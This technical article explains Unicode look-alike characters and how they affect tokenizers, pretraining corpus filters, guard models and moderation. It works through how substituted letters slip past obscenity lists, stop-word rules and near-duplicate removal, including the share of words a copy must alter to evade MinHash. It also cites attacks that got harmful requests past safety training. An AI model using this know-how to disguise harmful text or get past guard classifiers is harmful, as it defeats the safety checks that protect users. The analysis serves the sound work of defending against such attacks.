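# Unicode confusables in web pretraining data and their effects on safety filtering

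## Look-alike characters and the points where text is filtered

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character of the world's writing systems, and nearly all text on the web uses it. Some characters have different numbers but look the same on a screen, such as the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а. These are called confusables in Unicode, and are also known as look-alikes or homoglyphs. A reader will seldom notice that one has replaced the other, but software that compares stored text treats them as distinct characters, just like a and q.

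Look-alike characters matter for language models because much of their training text comes from web pages, and software, not people, does most of the sorting. Any reader can recognize an insult with one Cyrillic letter in it, but it won't match any entry in an ordinary list of banned words.

### One shape, two code points

A code point is the number that Unicode assigns to a character. Code points run from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal, which allows 1,114,112 values, according to *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's core specification. Latin small a has the code point U+0061 (97 in decimal), while Cyrillic small а has U+0430 (1,072). In UTF-8, the usual way of storing web text as bytes, the Latin letter takes one byte and the Cyrillic letter takes two.

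A glyph is the shape that appears on the screen, and a font is a collection of glyphs. Unicode defines the characters, but font makers decide how to draw them, and most fonts draw the same glyph for U+0061 and U+0430. Whether two characters look alike therefore depends partly on the reader's font and can't be determined from the stored text alone. A script is a set of letters and signs used to write one or more languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* gives the example of Russian and Ukrainian, which use different subsets of the Cyrillic script.

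Unicode avoids duplicate letters within a script, so English, French and German share a single Y. It encodes letters from different scripts separately even when they look identical, as with the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek o. In a technical note on the decision, Whistler (2023) gives several reasons. Readers of Latin, Greek and Cyrillic have long regarded the three as separate scripts. Older computer encodings already kept them separate, and a universal standard that merged them could not exchange data with those systems reliably. Merging would also break the conversion between capitals and small letters. Latin B becomes b in lowercase, while Cyrillic В becomes в, so with one shared capital a program would have to determine the language before it could lowercase a word. GSM 03.38, a mobile-phone character set, did merge the Greek capitals with their Latin look-alikes by leaving out lowercase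 Greek, but Whistler notes that such schemes never spread beyond their original specialized uses.

The duplicates are therefore deliberate, and they are also permanent, since the Consortium never removes a character or changes its code point.

Other look-alikes are versions of Latin letters. The full-width ａ (U+FF41) comes from East Asian character sets, in which a Latin letter could fill the same square as a Chinese character. The mathematical bold 𝐚 (U+1D41A) exists because bold type can carry meaning in a formula. Cyrillic а, by contrast, belongs to another alphabet, and the standard methods for cleaning up text depend on this difference.

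### Confusables in Unicode Technical Standard 39

Work on confusables began with spoofed domain names. In February 2002, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher described this kind of spoofing in *The Homograph Attack* and registered a variant of microsoft.com with Russian letters. Official rules on confusables still focus mainly on identifiers, such as domain names and user names, where a reader needs to know exactly which string is on the screen.

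Those rules are in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or Unicode Technical Standard 39, which reached version 18.0 in August 2026. Two strings are confusable under the standard if and only if they have the same skeleton. A string's skeleton is produced by a fixed procedure that replaces each character with a standard representative of its look-alikes. The test compares pairs of strings using a table and does not measure what any particular reader sees.

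The table is a file named confusables.txt. It covers about 6,565 characters, according to the blogger paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The Unicode Consortium built it from lists sent in by volunteers, some of them native speakers of the languages concerned, and from programs that searched fonts for characters with identical glyphs. Its editors dropped pairs that always looked distinct at common sizes. They then made the relation transitive, so if X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, the table also treats X and Z as alike. This produces some odd matches, which the Consortium accepts to keep the test simple. The Consortium gave priority to characters allowed in identifiers, so the table has gaps elsewhere.

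To sort confusable pairs into classes, the standard looks at the scripts of their characters. The script set of a string consists of the scripts that all its characters share. Digits, punctuation and mathematical letters count as common to every script, and Japanese, which mixes several scripts as a matter of course, counts as one writing system. If no script covers the whole string, the string is mixed-script text. The classes are then:

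- **Single-script confusables** look alike and have a script in common. The Croatian word "ljeto" (summer) can begin with the letters l and j or with a single character, ǉ (U+01C9), and both versions are Latin.
- **Mixed-script confusables** look alike and have no script in common, like "paypal" in Latin letters and "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic ones.
- **Whole-script confusables** are mixed-script confusables in which each string keeps to one script, like "scope" in Latin and "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic.

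"Mixed-script confusables" describes a pair of strings, while "mixed-script text" describes a single string, so the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" is not mixed-script text. A filter that searches for words with letters from two scripts will catch "pаypаl" but miss "ѕсоре". It will also miss "Circ1e", which contains a digit, and "C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾", which contains five mathematical letters. The Unicode Consortium lists both as single-script because digits and mathematical letters are common to all scripts. The filter is also likely to flag names such as Toys-Я-Us and HλLF-LIFE, which mix scripts on purpose without deceiving anyone.

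### Invisible characters, direction controls and misspellings

Writers can disguise a word without using any confusable, and the defences differ enough that it is worth keeping the methods apart.

Invisible characters have no glyph or width of their own. A zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) in the middle of an English word doesn't change how the word looks, but it prevents an exact match. Deleting such characters everywhere would be a mistake because Persian uses the non-joiner to distinguish some words. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian string that means "names of" without it and "a letter" with it.

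Text-direction controls, which are also invisible, exist so that Hebrew or Arabic can share a line with Latin text. A writer can also use them to make letters appear on screen in a different order from the one in which they are stored.

Leetspeak, as in "h4te", is a misspelling that the reader can see and decode. It needs only ASCII, the basic keyboard characters. It overlaps slightly with confusables, because Unicode's confusables table treats the digit 1 and the lowercase letter l as alike. "Ki1l" and "Kill" are therefore confusable by the official definition, while "H4te" and "Hate" are not.

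### NFC, NFKC and the skeleton

Normalization converts different encodings of the same or similar characters into one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) specifies four forms, of which NFC and NFKC matter most for web text.

NFC gives a single form to characters that have more than one exactly equivalent encoding. The letter é, for example, can be a single code point or an e followed by a separate accent character. NFC first splits every such letter into its parts, then puts the accents into a fixed order, then rejoins letter and accent wherever Unicode has a single code point for the combination. The result should look the same as the original. The World Wide Web Consortium recommends NFC for all web content.

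NFKC does all this and also replaces stylistic variants with the ordinary character. Full-width letters become normal ones, the ligature ﬁ becomes f and i, and a circled 1 becomes a plain 1. Here is what happens to three look-alikes of the Latin a:

| Input | Code point | After NFC | After NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width ａ | U+FF41 | ａ (unchanged) | a (U+0061) | a (U+0061) |
| Mathematical bold 𝐚 | U+1D41A | 𝐚 (unchanged) | a (U+0061) | a (U+0061) |
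| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | а (unchanged) | а (unchanged) | a (U+0061) |

NFKC does not convert Cyrillic а to Latin a because it merges only variants of the same character, and these are different characters that look alike. NFKC is right to keep them separate, since merging them would corrupt Russian text. But a developer who relies on NFKC alone to handle look-alikes will miss this substitution, which is the best-known case.

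NFKC can also change the meaning of text, as when it turns 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium calls the form most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers, and elsewhere warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", which includes the text in a web crawl.

The skeleton takes the opposite approach and goes by shape alone. The Unicode Consortium gives these steps:

1. Split accented letters into letter and accent. (This is the form NFD, which is NFC without the final joining.)
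2. Delete the characters that are invisible by default.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, the entry that the table gives for it. Cyrillic с becomes Latin c, and œ becomes o and e. A character with no entry stays as it is.
4. Apply NFD again.

Text with right-to-left letters first goes through an earlier stage, which puts the characters in the order a screen would show them and swaps mirrored signs such as < and >. "Pаypаl" with Cyrillic letters does not need this stage. Step 3 changes its two Cyrillic letters, and the result equals the skeleton of the Latin "Paypal", so the strings are confusable. A zero-width character inside the word would make no difference, since step 2 removes it.

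The skeleton and NFKC map some characters to different letters, so the skeleton is not just a stronger NFKC. For example, NFKC turns the old long s (ſ) into s, the letter it represents, but the table turns it into f because the two look alike. paultendo gives this example in *confusable detection without nfkc*, along with the mathematical bold capital I, which becomes I under NFKC and a small l in the table. paultendo found 31 such disagreements. A program that runs NFKC before it computes skeletons can therefore produce a different result from one that follows the standard.

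The Unicode Consortium explicitly says that skeletons are for comparing strings, not for rewriting text. A skeleton turns the number 11 into two lowercase l's, and it replaces Cyrillic letters in a Russian word with Latin ones wherever the table offers a match. This is harmless when the skeleton is only a key for checking whether two user names collide, but it would damage training text in a new way. Someone cleaning a corpus is left with a normalization form that keeps text readable but misses Cyrillic а, and skeletons, which catch Cyrillic а but make the text unfit for training.

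### From web page to model

A forum post might contain a slur written with a Cyrillic а. A crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, fetches the page, and another program extracts its text. Extraction removes formatting but keeps code points, so the Cyrillic а remains. A word bolded with ordinary web markup becomes plain, but the same word written in mathematical bold letters is unchanged.

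Next, **corpus filters** decide which crawled pages enter the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Language identification labels each page's language, and the developer sorts or discards pages by that label. Other rules may check for banned words or too many symbols, and trained classifiers may score pages for quality or toxicity. Look-alike text can cause these filters to admit the post with the disguised slur, or to discard a harmless page because the characters in its decorated heading resemble noise.

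How certain these errors are depends on the filter. A banned-word list that compares code points will miss the disguised slur unless someone has added that spelling or normalized the text in a way that covers it, because look-alike characters have different code points. A trained classifier may catch the slur if its training data included such spellings or if the rest of the sentence is enough to flag the post, so people have to measure its error rate.

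A tokenizer then splits the text that passes the filters into tokens, the units that the model processes. Replacing a letter with a look-alike usually changes the resulting tokens. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in this text, including any disguised text that the filters missed.

The next step is **refusal training**, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests, typically with example requests and the answers they want. This step changes the model's behaviour and doesn't remove any text. Tests are also needed to show whether a refusal learned from normally spelled requests carries over to the same requests in look-alike letters.

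Once the model is in use, a developer may add **guard models**, separate classifiers that check the user's prompt before the chat model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. A guard model can have its own tokenizer and training data, so the two models may differ in how well they interpret disguised text. The risk arises when the chat model can interpret a disguised request but the guard cannot. If neither can interpret it, the user gets a useless answer, and if only the guard can, little harm follows.

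**Moderation on platforms** checks what people, and increasingly models, post on social networks and forums. It often combines software, which processes code points, with human moderators, who see glyphs. The forum post started on such a platform, and whatever moderation misses there stays on the public web, where the next crawler collects it.

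## What a substituted letter does to tokens

A tokenizer passes a text model a list of numbers, one per token, so a look-alike character can affect the model only by changing those numbers. Anyone can work out the changes from published vocabularies and merge rules without running a model.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A program splits a large sample of text into bytes, which form the first vocabulary. It then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token and adds that token to the vocabulary. Each joining rule is called a merge. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order the program learned them. Tokens do not run from one word into the next, though in GPT-2 and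 many later models a token usually includes the space before its word.

The merges therefore reflect which byte sequences were common in the sample. A frequent English word such as "have" ends up as one token. Replacing the Latin a with Cyrillic а changes the single byte 61 (in hexadecimal) to the pair D0 B0. Merges that need 61 at that position can no longer apply, including the last one, which would have completed the word. Merges on either side of the letter still work.

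Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, print an example from GPT-2's tokenizer. They were testing whether look-alike letters could reveal that a model had trained on someone's documents, and they show the phrase "I have a dream" under three random choices of letters to replace. Their token numbers, matched with GPT-2's public vocabulary, give the following:

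| Word | Letters replaced | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| have | none | 423 | 1 |
| hаve | a | 289 (space + h), 16142 (а), 303 (ve) | 3 |
| hаvе | a, e | 289 (space + h), 16142 (а), 85 (v), 16843 (е) | 4 |
| a | none | 257 | 1 |
| а | a | 12466 (space + byte D0), 108 (byte B0) | 2 |
| dream | none | 4320 | 1 |
| dreаm | a | 288 (space + d), 260 (re), 16142 (а), 76 (m) | 4 |

When "hаve" is written with a Cyrillic а, GPT-2's tokenizer loses only the merges that cross the swapped letter. The Cyrillic letter has its own token, because the sample used to build the vocabulary contained some Russian, and "ve" remains a unit. paultendo overstates the effect in writing that a word with a Cyrillic а fragments into byte-level pieces.

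The stand-alone Cyrillic а does break into bytes, because of the order in which GPT-2 applies its merges. GPT-2 numbers merged tokens in the order it learned them and applies earlier merges first. The merge of a space with the byte D0, which begins many Russian words, is number 12466, and the merge of D0 with B0, the two bytes of а, is number 16142. The space therefore merges with D0, leaving B0 as a separate token. Inside a word, no space precedes the letter, so its two bytes stay together as one token.

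In ordinary spelling the phrase takes 4 tokens. The three disguised versions, with one, two and three letters replaced, take 5, 9 and 10. With three letters replaced, the text grows by about a fifth, from 14 bytes to 17, but the token count is two and a half times as large. Most of the added tokens come from the first replacement in a word. For example, replacing the a in "have" adds two tokens, and replacing the e as well adds only one more.

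Replacing a small share of letters with look-alikes is enough to change most of a text's tokens. If each letter has a 10% chance of replacement, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one swap. If such a word then takes three or four tokens instead of one, roughly 70% of the tokens in the text belong to altered words. This rough calculation agrees with a measurement from SilverSpeak, a study of AI-text detectors, in which replacing 10% of characters changed 70% of the tokens (cited in paultendo's *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*). Heavier substitution mostly adds tokens. In paultendo's own test, replacing 57% of the characters in a 95-line contract increased it from 881 tokens to 4,567 and multiplied the price of processing it by 5.2.

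### Normalization built into tokenizers

A tokenizer can fold some look-alikes before it applies any merges. *Normalizers*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used tokenizer library, lists the available steps, including NFC, NFKC, lowercasing, accent stripping and search-and-replace. The list does not include the skeleton from Unicode's confusables table, and paultendo knows of no tokenizer that uses it.

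*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of the Unicode normalization that models apply, documenting 14 existing tokenizers. The tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and BLOOM apply none, and neither does Mistral's Tekken. Qwen3 and Aya apply NFC. Only XGLM, a multilingual model from 2022, applies NFKC.

SentencePiece, the library behind several of these tokenizers, applies a variant of NFKC by default, but developers have tended to switch it off. Meta chose the library's "identity" setting, which applies no normalization, for Llama 2, according to paultendo, and Google's Gemma 2 also applies none. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* shows a normalizer for Gemma 3 that consists of a single search-and-replace step. Knowing which library a model uses is therefore not a reliable way to tell which characters its tokenizer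 folds. Anyone can check an open model, because its tokenizer files are public and one line of code prints the normalizer. Outsiders studying closed models depend on what the company releases, and paultendo could find no published tokenizer details for any Claude model after Claude 3.

Tokenizers also differ in how they handle a character that has no token of its own. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare et al., 2025) sorts the main model families into two groups. Byte-level tokenizers, which include those of OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Llama 3, OLMo and Qwen, can put any sequence of bytes in a token, even part of a character, as GPT-2 does with the stand-alone Cyrillic а. Byte-fallback tokenizers, which include those of Llama 2, Mixtral and Gemma 1 to 3, build their tokens from whole characters and keep a separate set of single-byte tokens for everything else. The paper's example is ꙮ, a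 Cyrillic letter that occurs in one 15th-century manuscript. Gemma 3 splits it into three byte tokens, while the common Cyrillic letters around it get ordinary tokens.

The two designs handle look-alikes in much the same way. Both can encode an unfamiliar character, but neither links it to the letter it resembles. A mathematical bold 𝐚 takes four bytes in UTF-8 and a full-width ａ takes three, so a word in either style can use several tokens per letter if the vocabulary has no tokens for those characters.

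WordPiece, the method used by BERT and many classifiers based on it, cannot fall back on bytes, so it replaces any word it can't assemble from its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, the multilingual version of BERT replaces the Turkish word "ineğin" (cow's) this way. An unknown token is worse than a string of fragments because every word the tokenizer fails on becomes the same token, and the model cannot distinguish an insult from a greeting written in decorative characters. Cyrillic а seldom causes this in a multilingual BERT, whose vocabulary covers Russian, but rarer look-alikes are more likely to.

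The designs fold the following:

| Design | Examples | é stored as two code points | Full-width ａ, bold 𝐚 | Zero-width characters | Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE, no normalization | GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 | not folded | not folded | kept | not folded |
| BPE with NFC | Qwen3, Aya | folded | not folded | kept | not folded |
| SentencePiece with NFKC | XGLM | folded | folded | removed or replaced | not folded |
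| WordPiece with accent stripping | lowercase versions of BERT | folded, accent lost | not folded | removed | not folded |
| Raw bytes | ByT5 | not folded | not folded | kept | not folded |

No tokenizer design in the table converts Cyrillic а to Latin a. But XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC normalization, which converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, so it produces the same tokens for both forms of a word. Firestone and colleagues overlook this when they write that all tokenizers would split visually identical strings differently.

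To measure how much this affects a model, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers. They then gave the models easy multiple-choice questions ("The capital of France is") in normal and altered spelling. When the English text was rewritten in full-width, script, circled and similar characters, the models lost on average 59% of their normal accuracy. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 9%, because that tokenizer applies NFKC, which converts characters like these to ordinary letters. The next best model lost 58%.

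Look-alikes from other scripts, such as Cyrillic о for Latin o, did much less harm, with an average loss of 11%. The models with XGLM's and Phi-3's tokenizers did best, losing 3% each. NFKC is unlikely to explain this, since it doesn't change Cyrillic letters and Phi-3's tokenizer doesn't use it. The benchmark has only about 28 English examples per type of change, so a difference of a few points may be due to one answer. The 28% loss with Aya's tokenizer seems too large to be due to one answer, but nothing in the tokenizer's design explains it.

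Folding has drawbacks, which may be why so few developers build it in. A model whose tokenizer applies NFKC cannot output superscripts or full-width letters, because its vocabulary no longer contains them. Removing zero-width characters also removes the non-joiners required in written Persian. Folding also happens inside one model's tokenizer, after corpus filtering, so it has no effect on a banned-word list used in that filtering or on a guard model with a different tokenizer.

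### Models that read bytes or pixels

Some models, such as Google's ByT5, use the bytes of the text as tokens instead of a learned vocabulary, so a substituted letter doesn't change the tokens for the letters around it. The word "have" is four tokens, and "hаve" with a Cyrillic а is five, but the tokens for h, v and e are the same in both. Altıntaş and colleagues found that their byte-level model handled misspellings well and lost only 6% of its accuracy on look-alikes from other scripts.

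But the byte model lost 58% on restyled text, about as much as the ordinary BPE models. Reading bytes limits the damage to the substituted letters, which doesn't help when every letter in a sentence is substituted. The bytes of a bold 𝐚 have no more in common with those of a plain a than the token numbers do. The byte model also needs more tokens for the same text. It uses 4.4 tokens per English word, against 1.1 to 1.8 for the other 13 tokenizers. With the same number of training tokens, it covered 100 gigabytes of text, while the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer covered 471.

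A model can also take an image of the rendered text as its input. If the font draws Latin a and Cyrillic а with the same glyph, the two produce the same pixels, so the model never receives the substitution. Zero-width characters don't appear in the image either. Bold and full-width letters do change the image, but their shapes still resemble the ordinary letters, while their code points do not. This design comes closest to what a human reader sees, and it also depends on the font. Where 1 and l look alike, the model has to tell them apart from context, as people do.

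### What the fragments tell a model

The model uses each token's number to look up a list of numbers called an embedding, which training has adjusted each time that token appeared. The embedding of token 423 reflects every ordinary "have" in the training data. When a Cyrillic letter replaces the "a", the model instead looks up the embeddings of a space followed by "h", the Cyrillic letter and "ve", and must infer the word from those.

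Wei and colleagues call such fragments rare subwords, but in their example the fragments are fairly common and only their sequence is rare. "Ve" occurs in many English words, and the Cyrillic а occurs in nearly every line of Russian. But the Cyrillic letter usually appears next to other Cyrillic letters, so its embedding holds little information about its use as a stand-in for Latin a. There are also many disguised spellings to learn. A word with three replaceable letters has seven disguised spellings, even with one look-alike per letter, and each gives a different sequence of tokens. Wei and colleagues count an average of 2.5 replaceable letters per word, using a conservative list of 28 substitutions.

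This is a particular problem for a classifier trained on a modest set of labelled examples. Its training data may contain an insult thousands of times in ordinary spelling and never in any of the seven other spellings. A large language model is trained on far more text, including misspelled and mixed-script text, and can use the rest of the sentence to infer the word. In "I hаve a dream", the other words are nearly enough to identify the altered one. paultendo reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted contracts correctly even with more than half of the characters replaced.

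Larger models seem to cope better with scattered character changes, but size helps less when text is completely restyled. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. As model size increased, the loss of accuracy on noisy English text, which includes look-alikes and typing errors, fell from 20% to 15% to 9%. On restyled text, the loss stayed between 57% and 60%.

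Other experiments isolate the effect of unusual tokens by changing how text is divided while keeping the letters the same. A string can usually be divided into valid tokens in many ways, but the tokenizer always picks the same one. Zheng and colleagues tested models on the other divisions. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the text was divided randomly and 90.8% when it was divided letter by letter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

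Models became able to answer normally during instruction tuning, when they learn to respond to requests. After pretraining alone, they often understood the text but treated the odd tokens as misspellings and imitated them, writing words like "haviin" in their replies. This matters for filtering because a small classifier that scores web pages has usually had no instruction tuning.

English is also a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages and found average losses of about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Fine-tuning only on English text tokenized in varied ways reduced the problem in other languages too.

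These figures don't measure resistance to look-alikes, though they are sometimes quoted as if they did. Both studies left the letters themselves unchanged, so a model that knows how its tokens are spelled can reconstruct the word. When a Cyrillic а replaces a Latin a, the model must also treat the Cyrillic letter as the Latin one it resembles. The results make it plausible that large models can understand words with substituted letters, but they don't measure how well.

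Token counts are even weaker evidence about safety. Firestone and colleagues cite Geh and colleagues (2025), who got harmful requests past models' safety training just by dividing the same text into different tokens, an attack that requires control of the tokenizer. Firestone and colleagues suggest that look-alikes could produce the same effect for someone who controls only the text, which is a reasonable guess that they did not test. Token counts can't confirm it, because a classifier that has seen a lot of mixed-script spam might even give a disguised insult a higher score than the plain one.

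## What published corpus filters do with look-alike text

Most corpus filter rules, such as "remove any page with fewer than 50 words", are simple enough to apply by hand, so a reader can work out from a published recipe what they do to a page with Cyrillic letters. When a rule uses a trained model's score, the reader can often predict whether the score will rise or fall, but not by how much.

### Rules and thresholds

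The best-known recipes start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google's C4 is the strictest about offensive words. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) removed every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene words and kept only lines that ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, describes a second release made without the word list.

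The filters for MassiveText, the corpus for DeepMind's Gopher model, check for signs that a page is ordinary English prose. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives the rules for web pages, now usually called the Gopher rules. A page must contain at least two of eight very common words, or stop words: the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with. At least 80% of its words must contain a letter. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of which websites such filters remove, also lists a length limit of 50 to 100,000 words.

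Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) scored each page in Facebook's *CCNet* by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They used a small model trained on Wikipedia and split each language's pages into three equal parts by score. They removed nothing on the basis of perplexity, but a later corpus, CC-100, includes only text with a low score.

Hugging Face's FineWeb combines the Gopher rules, at their original thresholds, with several of C4's rules and three new ones (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). It does not use C4's list of obscene words, and filters adult content by blocking web addresses. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) adapts the same rules to other languages automatically, with separate stop words and thresholds for each language.

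The rules have changed little since. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) still uses the Gopher thresholds and FineWeb's language threshold, and adds some stricter rules. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a training set that draws on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, and keeps the filtering already applied to its sources.

| Corpus | Language score required | Word and symbol rules | Duplicate removal | Other trained scores |
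|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | English, at least 0.99 | No word on the obscenity list; no curly brackets; at least 5 sentences | Exact match of three sentences | None |
| MassiveText | English only | 2 of 8 stop words; a letter in 80% of words; mean word length 3 to 10; at most 0.1 symbols per word | Near-duplicates | None |
| CCNet | Best language above 0.5 | None | Exact match of paragraphs | Perplexity, for sorting |
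| FineWeb | English, at least 0.65 | Gopher rules; several C4 rules; limits on short, repeated and unpunctuated lines | Near-duplicates, about 75% similar | Educational score of at least 3 out of 5 (FineWeb-Edu only) |
| FineWeb2 | 0.3 to 0.9, set per language | 2 stop words of the language; other rules adapted per language | As FineWeb | None |
| FLUX | English, at least 0.65 | Gopher rules; stop words at least 20% of all words; at most 25% non-alphanumeric characters | Near-duplicates | Either of two quality scores (0.025 or 0.76) |

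Of these six recipes, only CCNet's describes changing letters before a rule runs, and it does so only to find duplicates. Wenzek and colleagues lowercased each paragraph, replaced digits with 0 and stripped punctuation and accents, then compared the results. Stripping accents turns é into e but leaves Cyrillic а unchanged. For this reason, *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, uses a separate table for look-alikes. FLUX's normalization stage covers only line breaks and web addresses.

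Some developers normalize text before filtering it. *EstLLM* (2026), a project to improve language models' Estonian, applied NFKC to its corpus before running rules adapted from Gopher and C4. NFKC leaves Cyrillic look-alikes unchanged, so they still reach those rules.

### One page in three spellings

Take a 1,000-word English page that passes all of FineWeb's rules but contains one word from C4's obscenity list. Someone replaces Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes in one of three ways:

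- **One-word version:** one letter of the obscene word.
- **a-o version:** every a and o on the page. Judging by typical letter frequencies, this is about 16% of the letters and affects roughly half of the words.
- **a-e-o version:** every a, e and o, which is about 28% of the letters and affects roughly four-fifths of the words.

| Rule | One-word | a-o | a-e-o | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 obscenity list | Passes | Passes if the word has an a or o | Passes if the word has an a, e or o | Deduced |
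| Gopher, 2 of 8 stop words | Passes | Passes | Fails | Deduced |
| Gopher, letters in 80% of words | Passes | Passes | Passes | Deduced |
| FLUX, 20% stop words | Passes | Borderline | Fails | Estimated from word frequencies |
| Removal as a near-duplicate of the plain page | Likely | No | No | Deduced |
| English score of at least 0.65 | Almost certainly passes | Unknown | Unknown | Needs measurement |
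| Perplexity | Hardly changes | Rises | Rises further | Direction deduced |
| Quality and toxicity classifiers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Needs measurement |

C4's obscenity list misses a swear word spelled with look-alike letters, so a page where only that word is altered stays in the corpus. Heavier substitution can be less effective at evading the filter, because many swear words have i or u as their only vowel. Changing every a, e and o leaves those words intact, and C4 removes the page.

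The stop-word rule is the one that separates the two heavily altered versions:

| Stop word | After changing a and o | After changing a, e and o |
|---|---|---|
| the | Survives | Altered |
| be | Survives | Altered |
| to | Altered | Altered |
| of | Altered | Altered |
| and | Altered | Altered |
| that | Altered | Altered |
| have | Altered | Altered |
| with | Survives | Survives |

In the a-o version, "the", "be" and "with" are unchanged. A 1,000-word page will nearly always contain "the" and at least one of the others, so it passes. In the a-e-o version, only "with" is unchanged, so the page fails. This assumes that the program counts different words, as the rule's wording implies. If it counted occurrences, a page in the a-e-o version would pass if "with" appeared twice.

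The rule about letters catches neither version because Cyrillic а is also a letter. Even a program that recognized only Latin letters would find one in nearly every word, except mainly the word "a". The symbol rule doesn't catch them either, since Gopher's original version counts only hash signs and ellipses. Mean word length stays the same when one character replaces another. If a program counted bytes by mistake, the average for the a-e-o version would rise from about 4.7 to 6, still well below the limit of 10.

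Unicode puts circled letters such as ⓐ in a symbol category but also gives them its "alphabetic" property, so whether a page written in them passes the 80% rule depends on which of the two the program checks. C4's filter may drop a line that ends with a full-width full stop (．) because it doesn't recognize the punctuation.

FLUX also requires stop words to make up at least 20% of the text, which is a much harder test to pass. Gowtham and colleagues don't print their stop-word list, but it must be longer than Gopher's, whose eight words make up only about 17% of typical English. Common function words without an a or o, such as "the", "in", "is", "it" and "he", make up somewhat less than a fifth of ordinary English, so the a-o version is close to the limit. Excluding words with an e as well lowers the share to about a tenth or less, so the a-e-o version clearly fails.

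The 20% rule appears to matter in practice. In a test on 10,000 Common Crawl files, Gowtham and colleagues found that it removed 6.6 million pages, while the two-stop-word rule removed 0.4 million, even though the 20% rule ran later. These counts cover all web text, however, and don't show how many of the pages contained look-alikes.

### Near-duplicates

Much of the web consists of copies, so a disguised page may be an altered copy of a plain one. Removing duplicates by exact matching can leave the disguised text behind. For example, if someone copies a page and alters one word, CCNet can remove all the copied paragraphs except the one containing that word.

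FineWeb and FineWeb2 instead look for near-duplicate pages. They split each page into overlapping five-word sequences and compare pages by Jaccard similarity J, the number of sequences two pages share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both.

How much a few altered words reduce J can be worked out exactly:

1. A page of 1,000 words has N = 996 five-word sequences. Assume that all of them are different.
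2. Each word belongs to five sequences, except near the ends of the page. Altering k words that are at least five words apart therefore changes 5k sequences.
3. The plain and altered pages share the remaining N − 5k sequences.
4. Together they have N + 5k different sequences: the N original ones and the 5k new ones.
5. So J = (N − 5k)/(N + 5k).

Altering one word in a 1,000-word page lowers its Jaccard similarity to the original to 991/1,001, or 0.99. FineWeb aims to match pages that are at least 75% similar. Similarity falls to that level when about one word in 35 is altered, so a 1,000-word page stays above it with up to 28 altered words.

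The cut-off is gradual because FineWeb doesn't compare the full sets. It uses MinHash, a method that reduces each page to a short list of numbers, here 112 of them in 14 groups of eight. Any one number is the same for two pages with probability J, and the pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. Penedo and colleagues give the probability of this as 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴. For the 1,000-word page it works out as follows:

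| Words altered | J | Chance that FineWeb matches the two pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.90 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 96% |
| 28 | 0.75 | 78% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 42% |
| 50 | 0.60 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

A writer who wants a copy to count as a new page therefore has to change about 4% to 5% of its words, spread evenly through the text. Changing neighbouring words is less effective because they share sequences. Ten consecutive words belong to only 14 sequences in total, compared with 50 for ten scattered words.

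*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a sharper cut-off, with 9,000 numbers per page and a 99.4% chance of a match at a Jaccard similarity (J) of 0.80. It uses sequences of five GPT-2 tokens instead of five words. If an altered word becomes three tokens instead of one, it removes five sequences and adds seven, so a page with N sequences and k altered words has J = (N − 5k)/(N + 7k). For a 1,000-word page at about 1.3 tokens per word, J falls to 0.75 after roughly 32 altered words, so using tokens instead of words makes little difference.

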